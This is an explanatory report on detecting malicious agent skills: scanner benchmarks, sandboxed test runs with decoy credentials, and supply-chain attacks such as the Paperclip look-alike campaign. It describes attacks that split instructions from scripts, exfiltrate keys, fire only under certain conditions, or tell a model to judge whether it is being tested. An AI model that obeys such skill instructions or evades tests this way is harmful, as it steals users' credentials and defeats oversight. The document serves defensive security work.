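Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a scanner needs high recall and high precision to score well. The best configuration, a scanner from the software company Sentry with its language model turned on, flagged 3,880 of the 3,944 malicious skills, a recall of 98.4 per cent. It also flagged 937 harmless skills, so 3,880 of its 4,817 flags were correct, a precision of 80.5 per cent. Its F1 is 88.6 per cent.

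| Configuration | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 88.6% | 937 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 84.6% | 85.6% | 620 |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 80.7% | 1,465 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 56.6% | 67.6% | 2,542 |
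| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 59.1% | 50.9% | 1,215 |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 78.5% | 49.0% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 93.2% | 43.8% | 82 |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 67.3% | 40.2% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 99.5% | 35.5% | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Rules | 18.6% | 76.2% | 29.9% | 229 |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 70.0% | 24.0% | 244 |
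| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 28.5% | 13.3% | 858 |

AI-Infra-Guard is the scanner that ClawHub lists as A.I.G. The test did not include SkillSpector. Adding a language model raised Cisco's recall from 35.6 to 92.7 per cent and nearly quadrupled its false alarms. Legitimate skills also install helper programs, run commands and ask for passwords, so a model that has learned to flag these actions will flag legitimate skills too. The Sentry and Cisco scanners used small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini), so stronger ones might do better.

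The 98.4 per cent is the recall of the best scanner, Sentry's, across the whole benchmark. It caught 99.8 per cent of attacks in code and 97.6 per cent of attacks in instructions. The paper's abstract gives the 98.4 per cent as recall on malicious code and reports a collapse on malicious instructions, which the detailed results don't support. Recall did drop sharply between code and instructions for the other tools. AI-Infra-Guard fell from 99.2 to 74.8 per cent, Cisco's scanner with its language model from 96.5 to 83.1, and Cisco's rules alone from 46.9 to 18.7. The hardest attacks to detect were skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's language model each caught about a third of these. Legitimate skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to word its replies, so the malicious instructions look normal unless the reader asks whose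 purpose they serve.

VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full set, with a recall of 21.6 per cent, but near the top on the 703 skills from public registries, with 87.9 per cent. Of those 703, 609 delivered malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite as in ClawHavoc, and two accounts had published 569 of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3 per cent of the 609 but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords and keys. The researchers found these skills by following up public reports, so VirusTotal also had the benefit of hindsight, which it had lacked with the Yahoo Finance skill.

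VirusTotal's four false alarms probably also understate how often it flags harmless skills. ClawHub had used VirusTotal in its screening since February, so many of the skills it flagged were probably gone before the researchers chose their harmless set.

### Attacks divided between instructions and code

The benchmark also covered eleven tools built for other purposes. Five look for malicious software packages and six for prompt injection, which is text written to take control of a language model. DataSentinel, one of the prompt-injection tools, caught 99.7 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Another, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the set. It still had an F1 of 66.4 per cent because half the skills were malicious. Eight of the twelve configurations in the table scored lower, so F1 on an evenly divided set is a poor guide to which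 scanner is usable.

Package scanners look for suspicious code, and prompt-injection detectors look for suspicious text. When an attack is split between SKILL.md and a script, each half can look like normal work, as in the PowerPoint skill with the backup step.

Running a tool of each kind and combining the verdicts doesn't fix this. When the researchers accepted a flag from either tool, the pairs that caught the most attacks also flagged most or all of the harmless skills. When they required both tools to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught 5 per cent of attacks or less. The two verdicts contain no information about how a skill's instructions and code fit together, so no rule for combining them can recover it.

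Divided attacks were not especially hard for scanners that read the whole package to detect. Sentry's full scanner caught 99.8 per cent of them, AI-Infra-Guard 99.1 and Cisco's language-model mode 98.9. The divided attacks in the benchmark end in a download or a script that acts on a prepared file, which leaves something concrete to detect. Attacks written entirely as instructions were harder for most of the scanners.

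*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that traces links between a package's files. In its example, a skill for troubleshooting remote connections, SKILL.md asks the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud login details to the bundle and names a server, and a script sends the bundle there. The scanner first lists every sensitive operation in the package, such as reading a file or contacting a server. It then builds a graph connecting operations that handle the same data, which links the login details in the settings file to the upload in the script. Finally, it assesses the connected chain using fixed patterns and a language model.

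Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills from ClawHub. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and raised 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 93 per cent. On the same set, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 96 per cent and a false-positive rate of 23 per cent, roughly in line with its results in the larger benchmark. When Wang and colleagues removed the language model from the final judgement, false alarms rose from 5 to 49. With other models, recall ranged from 70 to 95 per cent and the false-positive rate from 5 to 24 per cent, so a scan report should name the model as well as the scanner.

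### When malicious skills are rare

These tests use fairly equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, but malicious skills are much rarer in registries. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, which is about the 0.16 per cent that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, better than any in the MalSkillBench table, would catch 144 of the 160. It would also flag about 1,997 of the 99,840 harmless skills. Of the 2,141 flagged skills, about one in fifteen would be malicious, a precision of 6.7 per cent.

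The same arithmetic with the measured rates gives these results:

| Scanner | Caught, of 160 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 90% recall, 2% false positives | 144 | 1,997 | 6.7% |
| Sentry, full | 157 | 23,388 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 139 | 15,475 | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 46 | 2,047 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |

The false-alarm figures may be too high for a real registry, because the harmless skills in the benchmark were popular ones, which probably do more than the average skill. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed by hand that 400 of the 620 it flagged were malicious. Precision fell from 95 per cent on the test set to 65 per cent, which they attribute to the rarity of malicious skills. The 220 false alarms were 0.15 per cent of the skills scanned, whereas the test set's false-alarm rate of 5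 per cent would have produced about 7,500. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the tool missed, because the researchers reviewed only the ones it flagged. A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by scanning skills it has already reviewed.

A precision of 6.7 per cent is still useful for deciding which skills to read. At 15 to 30 minutes per skill, reviewing the 2,141 flagged skills would take 535 to 1,070 hours, compared with at least 25,000 hours for the whole registry. But that precision is too low for automatic rejection, which would turn away about fourteen honest authors for every attacker.

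Sorting the flagged skills by score may not help much, since the top scorers in Chen and colleagues' survey were mostly legitimate security tools. A better order starts with the skills whose descriptions don't mention the flagged behaviour. A language model can do some of this sorting. Chen and colleagues propose running rules on every skill, at more than 100 skills a second, and using the slower model only on the 2 per cent or so that the rules leave in doubt. They estimate this would cut costs about fiftyfold, but the model would never read an attack that the rules missed. Liu and colleagues' tool also filters by rules first, and it caught only 9 of the 100 malicious skills in Wang's test, though they designed it for a survey and not as a scanner.

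### Using a scan result

A flag is a reason to open the file at the line the scanner reports and check whether the skill's description covers what happens there. NVIDIA recommends blocking a release on any critical or high-severity finding until someone fixes or formally accepts it. This suits authors checking their own skills before publication, because they can change the code. A user with somebody else's skill can approve it, reject it or ask the author about it, as in the manual review.

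A clean result is weaker evidence than it appears. In the registry of 100,000, one skill in 625 is malicious before any scan. After a clean result from the example scanner, the figure is about one in 6,100. After a clean result from VirusTotal, using its recall on the full benchmark, it is still about one in 800. These figures assume that attackers don't try to avoid detection, but many of the scanners are free to download, so attackers can test a package against them before publishing it. Malicious skills repackaged to look harmless passed most of the scanners researchers tested, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Cisco warns users of its own scanner that "No findings" does not mean no risk, and that human review remains essential.

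The scan report should list the files that the scanner examined. SkillSpector's sample report gives each file's type, length and whether it can execute. The reviewer compares this list with the one made from the folder itself and treats any file missing from the scanner's list as unread. Compiled programs, images and password-protected archives are the most likely to be missing. ClawHub rejects skills that contain compiled Python until Tencent fixes A.I.G, because the current version cannot inspect those files. The scanner's list will also omit any program that the skill downloads later. A large package may exceed a scanner's limits. OpenClaw's testing notes describe a cap of 128 items on one check and 15 minutes on each run, and a result that hits the item cap stays marked as partial. The report should also name the scanner's version, the analysers that ran and the exact version of the skill.

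## Running a package under observation before use

A program that steals a password has to read it from a file and send it over a network, however its author names the script, words the instructions or writes the code. Someone watching the computer can record both actions. In an observed test run, the tester installs the package on an isolated machine, has an agent carry out several tasks with it, records the file, process and network activity, and compares the record with the skill's description. With math-calculator, the agent received only the number 391, but a network record would have shown a connection to a fixed address, which arithmetic does not need.

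*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a record adds by giving the same set of language models different evidence about 140 skills, 80 malicious and 60 harmless.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and findings from pattern rules | 28 | 3 |
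| Files and the record of a test run | 63 | 5 |
| Files, rule findings and run record | 68 | 5 |

The run record helped with both kinds of error. The team ran each skill only once and did not include skills written to defeat this method, so the gain could be smaller against an attacker who expects a test.

Attacks made entirely of instructions leave much less to record than malicious code, which left a median of seven matching file, process or network events per skill in *MalSkillBench*. Instructions that only change what the agent writes leave no such events, so a tester should keep the agent's replies too.

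### The test machine

The test machine should hold nothing worth stealing. Truong-Le and colleagues used a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and ran the skill under a user account without administrator rights. They kept the original package read-only and gave the agent a copy.

One recorder logged system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Another captured network traffic, and a third compared the home and temporary folders before and after the run. The overlap is useful because a script that writes a file and then deletes it leaves no difference between the two snapshots, but its system calls stay in the log. The system call recorder also has to follow every program that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, because a script can start a second program to do an upload.

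The tester has to decide whether to let outgoing traffic through. Liu and colleagues, in the registry study that confirmed 157 malicious skills, monitored it without forwarding it. This protects outsiders, but if a skill tries to download a program, the tester sees only the attempt and not what the program would have done. Letting traffic through gives a fuller record but carries some risk. Most connections are encrypted, and an ordinary capture of these shows the address and the amount of data sent, not the contents.

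### Fake credentials

Since the machine holds no real secrets, the tester plants fake ones, known as canaries or honeytokens. They look like passwords or keys but open nothing, and no legitimate task needs them. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating such decoys, therefore counts any contact with one as a clear violation. That is too strict for testing skills, because an agent looking for a settings file may open a decoy by accident. A decoy leaving the machine is much stronger evidence of a violation.

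*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a simple way to make decoy credentials. Each decoy ends in six random letters or digits, which allows about 2.2 billion endings, so a tester can trace any decoy that turns up to a single test. The tester puts the decoys where real credentials would be, such as a project's settings file, and afterwards searches every output channel for the exact text. The search will miss a decoy that a script has encoded or encrypted before sending. According to the paper, an agent cannot tell these decoys from real values by their form. That seems doubtful because every decoy begins with the word CANARY, so it is safer to copy the format of a real key.

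*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for how many to plant. If a computer holds m real credentials and k decoys, and a thief who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β allows for thefts that the monitor misses. On a working computer with three real credentials and nine decoys, the chance is at most 75 per cent. On a test machine m is zero, so the fraction is 1 even with a single decoy. In a test, then, it matters less how many decoys there are than whether they sit where the script will look.

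Malicious skills look for credentials in fairly predictable places. Li and colleagues, in their security analysis of the skill format, cite a July 2026 campaign that targeted cloud-provider tokens, package-manager credentials, container settings and project environment files. They also warn about environment variables, the named values that the operating system passes to each program, which often contain API keys. Reading one leaves no trace in the file record, so a tester should plant decoys there as well and check the network record for them.

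### Choosing what to ask

The choice of tasks affects the result more than any other part of the procedure. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran skills on tasks chosen without looking at the package's source and caught 8 per cent of the malicious skills in one benchmark and 4 per cent in another. Their full system caught 96 and 95 per cent. In that system, a language model first reads the package, picks out behaviour that seems to go beyond its description, and writes tasks meant to trigger it. The samples behind the low figures were probably small, since most rates in that comparison are multiples of 4 per cent, but sampling error can't explain a gap of about 90 points.

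The tester uses the notes from a manual review, which have an entry for each condition, file and address, to decide what to try. If the code looks for a certain file, the tester creates it. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) prepare files and mock accounts for each task. Where a skill needs an outside application, they supply a fake one, such as a stand-in Gmail command that records how the skill tries to use it. Their method caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones.

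Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times, on requests that a language model wrote to cover typical use, unusual input and hostile input. They also started skills through their documented entry points. This is worth doing for any bundled script, because the tester can run it without waiting for the agent to choose it.

The tester should also run each task once without the skill. Agents list folders, install libraries and open files on their own initiative, so the record of a run with the skill includes those actions too. When Li, Ying and colleagues left out this comparison, their average false-positive rate rose from about 3 per cent to 10 per cent.

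### Comparing the record with the description

For the invented form-filling skill, whose validate.py uploads each completed form, the comparison might look like this.

| Record | Expected from the description | Test run |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reads the form and answers, writes a completed copy | As expected |
| Processes | Runs two Python scripts | As expected |
| Network | Nothing | The second script connects to an outside server and sends about as much data as the form contains |
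| Agent's reply | The form is ready | As expected |

Someone who had never opened validate.py could find the upload this way. The record does not show why the upload happens, so the tester still has to read line 36 or ask the skill's author.

Li, Ying and colleagues give examples of the same kind of mismatch. Oura Briefing's description said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed, but its clean-up script had no such check and deleted the decoy files. Mission Control, described as a read-only dashboard, had a setup script that made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine. EmotionWise sent text to the service named in its description, but it also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. The researchers labelled it malicious without saying which credentials it read. A skill that calls a web service normally has to read its own key,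 so a reviewer would want that detail before rejecting the skill.

Automated judges can misread a run record. Truong-Le and colleagues' system labelled the harmless skill research-lookup malicious because its documentation contained the vendor's installation command and its code sent an API key to the service that issued it. According to the same report, the test run produced no evidence of malware.

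### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues' study is the largest use of test runs on published skills so far. They narrowed their January 2026 collection in stages.

| Stage | Skills left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in a static scan | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Caused a suspicious event in a test run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

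The static scan used 14 patterns and a language model that helped judge the instructions. The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 candidates in its own container, with fake keys planted and a 60-second limit per run. They passed a skill on for review if it sent a fake key to an outside address, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

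Two reviewers then independently examined each of the 762 skills. They read the logs and the flagged code, compared the documentation with the skill's behaviour, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both gave it at least a 2. They disagreed about nine skills and settled each after finding further evidence, such as a network capture of a credential being sent. Most of the 605 skills they did not confirm were legitimate tools that do alarming things for good reasons, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. A suspicious event in a test run therefore pointed to a malicious skill only about one time in five, and the reviewers had to rule out the rest.

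The 157 skills confirmed as malicious are 0.16 per cent of those collected. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6 per cent for the whole process, but the test was easy because none of its harmless skills had matched a pattern in the static scan and its malicious ones came from the 157 already confirmed. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, which is better evidence of the process's precision.

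The 0.16 per cent is probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much. Two researchers read a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates to find out what the test runs had missed. They judged that 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, 4.9 per cent were legitimate security tools, and 1.9 per cent were attacks that needed more than one session to work. Scaled up to all 4,130 candidates, the last group would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the total to 0.24 per cent. If every unfired trigger also hid an attack, the total would be about 4,100 skills, or 4 per cent.

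The upper figure is hard to believe. Liu and colleagues call this group "dormant malware" in an appendix, but nobody saw those skills do anything. The label is based on two people's judgment of what the code would do, and plenty of harmless programs behave differently depending on the date or the machine. It also fits badly with the study's own account of the 605. If most of them were legitimate tools, those tools would make up at least 7 per cent of the unconfirmed candidates, but the sample found 5 per cent. None of these figures covers the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, because the researchers ran only a small sample of them, for the precision test.

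### SkillDetonate

Searching network traffic for a planted key fails if the script compresses or encrypts the key before sending it. For example, a skill's script might read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, compress it and upload the result. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a system that follows the secret itself.

1. SkillDetonate starts an ordinary coding agent in a container, with the skill installed, and records system calls from the operating system's kernel, outside the agent.

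2. The script asks for the key. A layer between the programs and the disk checks which file the script wants. The skill's own files open normally. For any file on a list of sensitive ones, the layer returns a labelled stand-in, such as #data1, and the real file stays closed. Any other file appears not to exist.

3. SkillDetonate traces the label. The script has read marked data, so every file it writes afterwards counts as marked, including the compressed copy, in which the text "#data1" no longer appears. If the agent displays the key instead, the label enters the model's context window. The model never sees a real secret, so if it later writes a command containing #data1, the data must have come from that file.

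4. Some skills write new instructions while they run. No scan before installation can find these, because the file does not exist yet. When a new instruction file appears in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate passes its text to the agent in the same session, and the agent treats it like the original SKILL.md.

5. Two rules decide the verdict. Marked data must not go to any network address outside a trusted list, so the upload of the compressed key breaks the rule. Once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to allowed folders, and it may not install or run a program from an untrusted source.

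The secrecy rule depends on the list of sensitive files, which by default covers things like SSH keys and password files. A tester checking the form-filling skill would have to add the user's form to the list, since otherwise uploading it might not count as a leak.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from the SkillJect benchmark and on versions of the same skills altered to look harmless while keeping the attack.

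| Skills | Share caught |
|---|---|
| SkillJect, original | 98.0% |
| SkillJect, two versions altered by Ji and colleagues | 96.7% and 95.3% |
| SkillJect, version altered by another team's method | 89.3% |
| Real malicious skills, average of the original and two altered versions | 87.3% |

The 97 per cent detection rate in the paper's abstract is the average for the original and the team's own two altered versions (96.7 per cent). Including the other team's version lowers the average to 94.8 per cent. That version is arguably the fairest test, because SkillDetonate's designers did not make it. The false-positive rate averaged 2 per cent, based on three false alarms from 50 harmless skills, each tested in three versions. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be twice that.

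With the labels removed, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but its false-positive rate rose to 16 per cent because it could no longer tell a skill that reads a sensitive file and separately uses the network from one that sends the file out. Without the step that follows new instructions, it caught only 30 per cent of the skills whose instructions appear during the run.

The real skills came from the 703 in MalSkillBench. Ji and colleagues kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a Linux container. The resulting detection rate looks more like an upper bound than the lower bound they describe, because leaving out skills that the test machine cannot run raises the score. If the 81 excluded skills counted as misses, the rate for the original versions would fall from 87.6 to about 78 per cent. Cisco's scanner, using only static rules, caught 98.6 per cent of the 622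 in their original form but only about 10 per cent of the altered versions, so observation is most useful against attackers who disguise their skills.

A run takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. A team could test a dozen skills in half an hour. Testing all 98,380 skills in Liu's collection would take one machine 174 days, so a registry would need many machines or a lightweight first stage like Liu's. Most flags would still be false alarms, as with the scanners, because malicious skills are so rare.

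### What SkillDetonate missed

Ji and colleagues sorted every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed by cause.

| Cause, most common first | What happened | What a tester could change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not act | It read the harmful instruction and did not carry it out | Vary the requests, run scripts directly, count refusals |
| The environment lacked something | The attack needed a live server, a key or an account | Supply mock services and fake accounts |
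| Time ran out | The run exceeded 900 seconds | Allow longer runs |

They conclude that none of these is a flaw in the design, since SkillDetonate reliably judged whatever the agent did. That is a fair description of the detector, but it gives users little reassurance, because SkillDetonate can only label a skill malicious or safe, and it labelled all of these safe.

A test run may also miss harmful behaviour because a careful model refuses to carry it out, which leaves the system calls looking clean. A less careful model on the user's own machine might comply. Lan and Xiao therefore use a separate verdict for harmful behaviour that the agent blocked. In one of their cases, the agent opened a report-writing skill's helper script, saw that it would send login details to a remote server, and refused to run it. They still classed the skill as harmful. Truong-Le and colleagues also count blocked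 steps, but only after tracing them to lines in the skill's files, because an agent's statement that it refused to steal something doesn't show that it was asked to.

Bundled scripts avoid part of this problem. Once the agent starts a script, no model decides whether each line should run, so harmful behaviour fails to appear mainly when some condition it needs is missing.

### Conditions the test does not meet

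Stealth Ops, one of the 157 skills in Liu's study, downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, the computer's name suggests a production system and the time is outside working hours. A test run at noon under an ordinary account on a machine with a random name meets none of those conditions. Using an ordinary account is still sensible, but in this case it would have hidden the attack.

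More runs help only if they vary whatever triggers the hidden action. If one request in five triggers it, five varied requests will all miss it about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and it takes 14 to bring that below 5 per cent. If the action waits for a date next month, a thousand runs today will miss it. A reviewer can look for such conditions in the code, then change the clock, the machine's name or the available files to meet them. If the script takes instructions from a remote server, the condition may not be in the package at all.

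An attacker can also write a package that tries to detect when it is being tested. Liu and colleagues note that a container leaves signs in its file system and timing. Ji and colleagues add that a skill can include instructions for the model to judge whether it is in a test. Realistic machines and varied requests make detection harder, but no test can rule it out.

The agent may also run a script on one occasion and solve the same task without it on the next. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once and did not measure how much their results would change on a second run. SkillSentry therefore reports a skill as "unresolved" when the run never reached the behaviour it was meant to test. A tester can similarly list the scripts that ran and the conditions that never arose. Any script or branch that did not run is still unexamined unless someone has read it.

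## Making sure the approved code is the code that runs

Reading, scanning and testing a package cover only the version that exists at the time. The agent may use the package months later, after its files have changed or a library they depend on has a new release. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Approval normally attaches to a skill's name or source, not to its contents. In Claude Code, for example, users often get skills inside plugins, which are bundles of extensions listed in a catalogue called a marketplace. When a user installs a plugin, Claude Code writes the plugin's name and its marketplace's name into a settings file, according to Anthropic. That entry doesn't record what was in the plugin. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the skill format itself. Agents use whatever is in the skill's folder without comparing it with what the user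 approved, so if the author or a hijacker changes the skill, the new version keeps the original approval.

A change made after approval is harder to detect in a bundled script than in instructions. A new line in SKILL.md telling the agent to upload a form would enter the context window, where the model might refuse it or an auditor might find it later. If only validate.py changes, the model writes the same command as before and may well get back the same "Validation passed", so the transcript can be identical to one from a run with the approved script.

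### Updates from the author or a hijacker

The simplest way for approved code to change is through an update. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that if a plugin's author sets a version number, users receive changes only when that number changes. This keeps unfinished work away from users, but the author, or anyone who takes over the author's account, can change the number. In April, GitHub (2026) released gh skill, a command that installs skills from its site and leaves updating to the user. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, a user who names no version gets the latest release, or the current state of the repository if it has no releases. Two colleagues who install the same skill a week apart can therefore get different code.

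Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a July 2026 campaign in which someone copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and made the copy malicious after people had begun installing its skills.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a look-alike domain and copies Paperclip's repository into a GitHub organisation with a similar name |
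| 5 July | skills.sh, a public registry run by the company Vercel, first lists installs; the skill files still match the genuine ones |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository, outside the skill files |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places; the skills appear on the registry's trending list the same day |
| 1 August | Zenity finds the skills |
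| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The setup guide told the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, and the agent opened the guide only when it needed to install Paperclip. Some of the skills also referred to one another, so a skill could lead the agent to the harmful command without containing it. Anyone who rechecked only the SKILL.md of the skill they used could have missed the change.

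The registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family, but Zenity stresses that these are not separate users. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, probably because people were installing the whole family at once and adding six to the total. Zenity later saw individual counters near 300,000, which is probably closer to the number of times someone installed the family, though it would include repeat installs. Installing the skills did not by itself steal anything, because the agent still had to follow the setup guide or run the altered software. Zenity does not know how many people lost credentials.

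The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes attackers who let downloads of their skills build up for six days before changing the files. The skills stayed available for another 22 days, so most installs probably came after the change. For those users, the marketplace's failure to recheck the files mattered more than any approval they had given earlier. The attackers also put two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, where researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

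### New releases of a library

A script can run different code after review even if nobody edits it, because it loads libraries that other people maintain. The security company SafeDep demonstrated this with Python's inline metadata, a comment at the top of a script that lists the libraries it needs.

SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes an example skill, helpful-formatter, that tells the agent to tidy code files by running helper.py with a tool called uv. A comment in the script lists a library, halo4, without a version, so uv downloads the latest halo4 from PyPI into a temporary environment and runs the script. Everything is harmless on the day of the review, but if the owner of halo4 later publishes a malicious version, the next run can download it even though nothing in the skill's folder has changed. SafeDep does not consider this a flaw in uv, because script authors can specify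 a version and the Python standard recommends that they do.

When language models write scripts, they sometimes invent plausible names for libraries that don't exist, and Li and colleagues cite cases in which attackers registered such names. A reviewer should reject a script that names a library nobody has published.

PromptArmor, which sells checks on AI products, found in *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* that 133,074 of 1,046,413 unique skills (12.7 per cent) import an outside package. The count does not separate skills that require a fixed version of the package from those that don't.

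Pinning a version means naming exactly one. The Agent Skills guide to scripts tells authors to pin versions, but its example accepts any release of a library from 4.12 up to but not including 5, so a malicious 4.99 would be accepted. The guide also recommends creating a lock file, which is safer. A lock file lists the exact version of every library the script needs, directly or indirectly, with a hash of each download.

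### Replaced pages

Instructions outside the package can also change after the review. If SKILL.md tells the agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, whoever controls the page can rewrite those steps. The fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc similarly kept the harmful program outside the skill.

The security company AIR tested this with a skill called brand-landingpage and published its results on 22 June 2026. The skill's stated purpose was to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

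In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no harmful code in the skill's file. The file told the agent to treat Stitch's documentation as the "ground truth", install the software if it was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool. The only problem was the link, which went to a domain that AIR controlled. At first it led to Google's genuine documentation, but once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. The agent read the new page, but in an ordinary run it would not have read the script.

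| What AIR reported | What others have confirmed |
|---|---|
| Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, passed the skill | The Hacker News agrees that these tools judge only the submitted files; another security company, Trail of Bits, separately got test skills past several scanners |
| A popular collection accepted the skill | Hoppe found the submission, the review and the file on GitHub |
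| The skill's link did not go to Google | Hoppe found the address in the file |
| About 26,000 agents ran the script, some on corporate accounts | Nobody; AIR counted them from the email addresses it received |
| AIR could have taken full control of every one of those agents | Nobody |

AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills when it published these figures, which is a reason to be cautious about the last two rows. The method doesn't depend on them. A reviewer who looked up where Google hosts Stitch could have caught the wrong address on the first day, but that check would not help if an attacker later took over a genuine documentation site.

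Two counts suggest how many skills might be open to this. One found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5 per cent), with 6.7 million installations in total, take instructions from untrusted outside sources. Li and colleagues cite it as a survey, and SiliconANGLE attributes the same figures to AIR's own researchers. PromptArmor found an outside web address in 522,456 (49.9 per cent) of its unique skills, but this much broader count includes links to reference pages and even placeholder addresses in examples. AIR's count is closer to the risk its test demonstrated, but it depends on AIR's judgement of which sources are untrusted, and AIR sells protection against them. Neither count measures how many of the linked pages have changed.

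### Copies that survive a removal

Sometimes a skill is found to be malicious after people have installed it, even though its files haven't changed. Vercel and GitHub took down the Paperclip look-alikes quickly, but according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, people who had installed them still had to remove their own copies. Zenity warned that copies might also remain in other repositories and on sites that collect skills from elsewhere. Li and colleagues explain that a skill is a folder of ordinary files, and the format has no mechanism for withdrawing copies that people have already installed.

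Such copies are common. PromptArmor gathered about 1.95 million skills from several marketplaces and GitHub, but only about 1.05 million were distinct. Removing a skill from one site may therefore leave the same files available elsewhere. AIR's test skill was still in the public collection on 23 September, three months after AIR explained what it was.

### A procedure for keeping approved code fixed

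1. Copy the approved package into a repository that the team controls, and let agents install skills only from there. Vaughan (2026), in *gh skill*, gives a simple version: a developer installs a named release into the project's folder and saves it with the project, and everyone who copies the project gets the same files. When fetching the original, the reviewer should name a commit, which identifies one exact state of a repository. A release tag is only a label, and its owner can usually move it to different code, as MPT Solutions' *Your Claude Plugin Marketplace Needs More Than a Git Repo* warns.

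2. Record a hash for every file, including reference documents and hidden files. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file's contents, and with a modern method such as SHA-256 a change to a single character gives a different value. The list belongs outside the skill's folder, somewhere the agent cannot write, because a script that can alter validate.py can also alter a list stored beside it.

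3. Lock every library to an exact version and hash. For Python scripts, uv can create the lock file from the inline comment. The team saves the lock file with the skill and records its hash too.

4. Remove every step that fetches code or instructions during use. The reviewer copies the documentation the skill needs into its folder, and the team installs any required programs in advance. A weather skill still has to fetch the weather, but it doesn't need to fetch a program or a new set of instructions. Limits on network access can enforce this rule when a reviewer has missed a download.

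5. Compare the hashes before each run and stop if any of them differ. The agent should not do the comparison itself, because a hostile skill could tell it to skip the step. In Claude Code, a team could do it with a hook of its own. Making the folder read-only keeps a file from changing between the comparison and the run.

6. Review the differences whenever an update arrives. A line-by-line comparison shows the reviewer where to start, and it should cover the lock file as well as the scripts. A full review and a test run follow, since a small edit can change how untouched code behaves. It also helps to wait a few days before adopting a new library release. Researchers caught both of the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages within two hours, although a short wait would not have helped with the skills.

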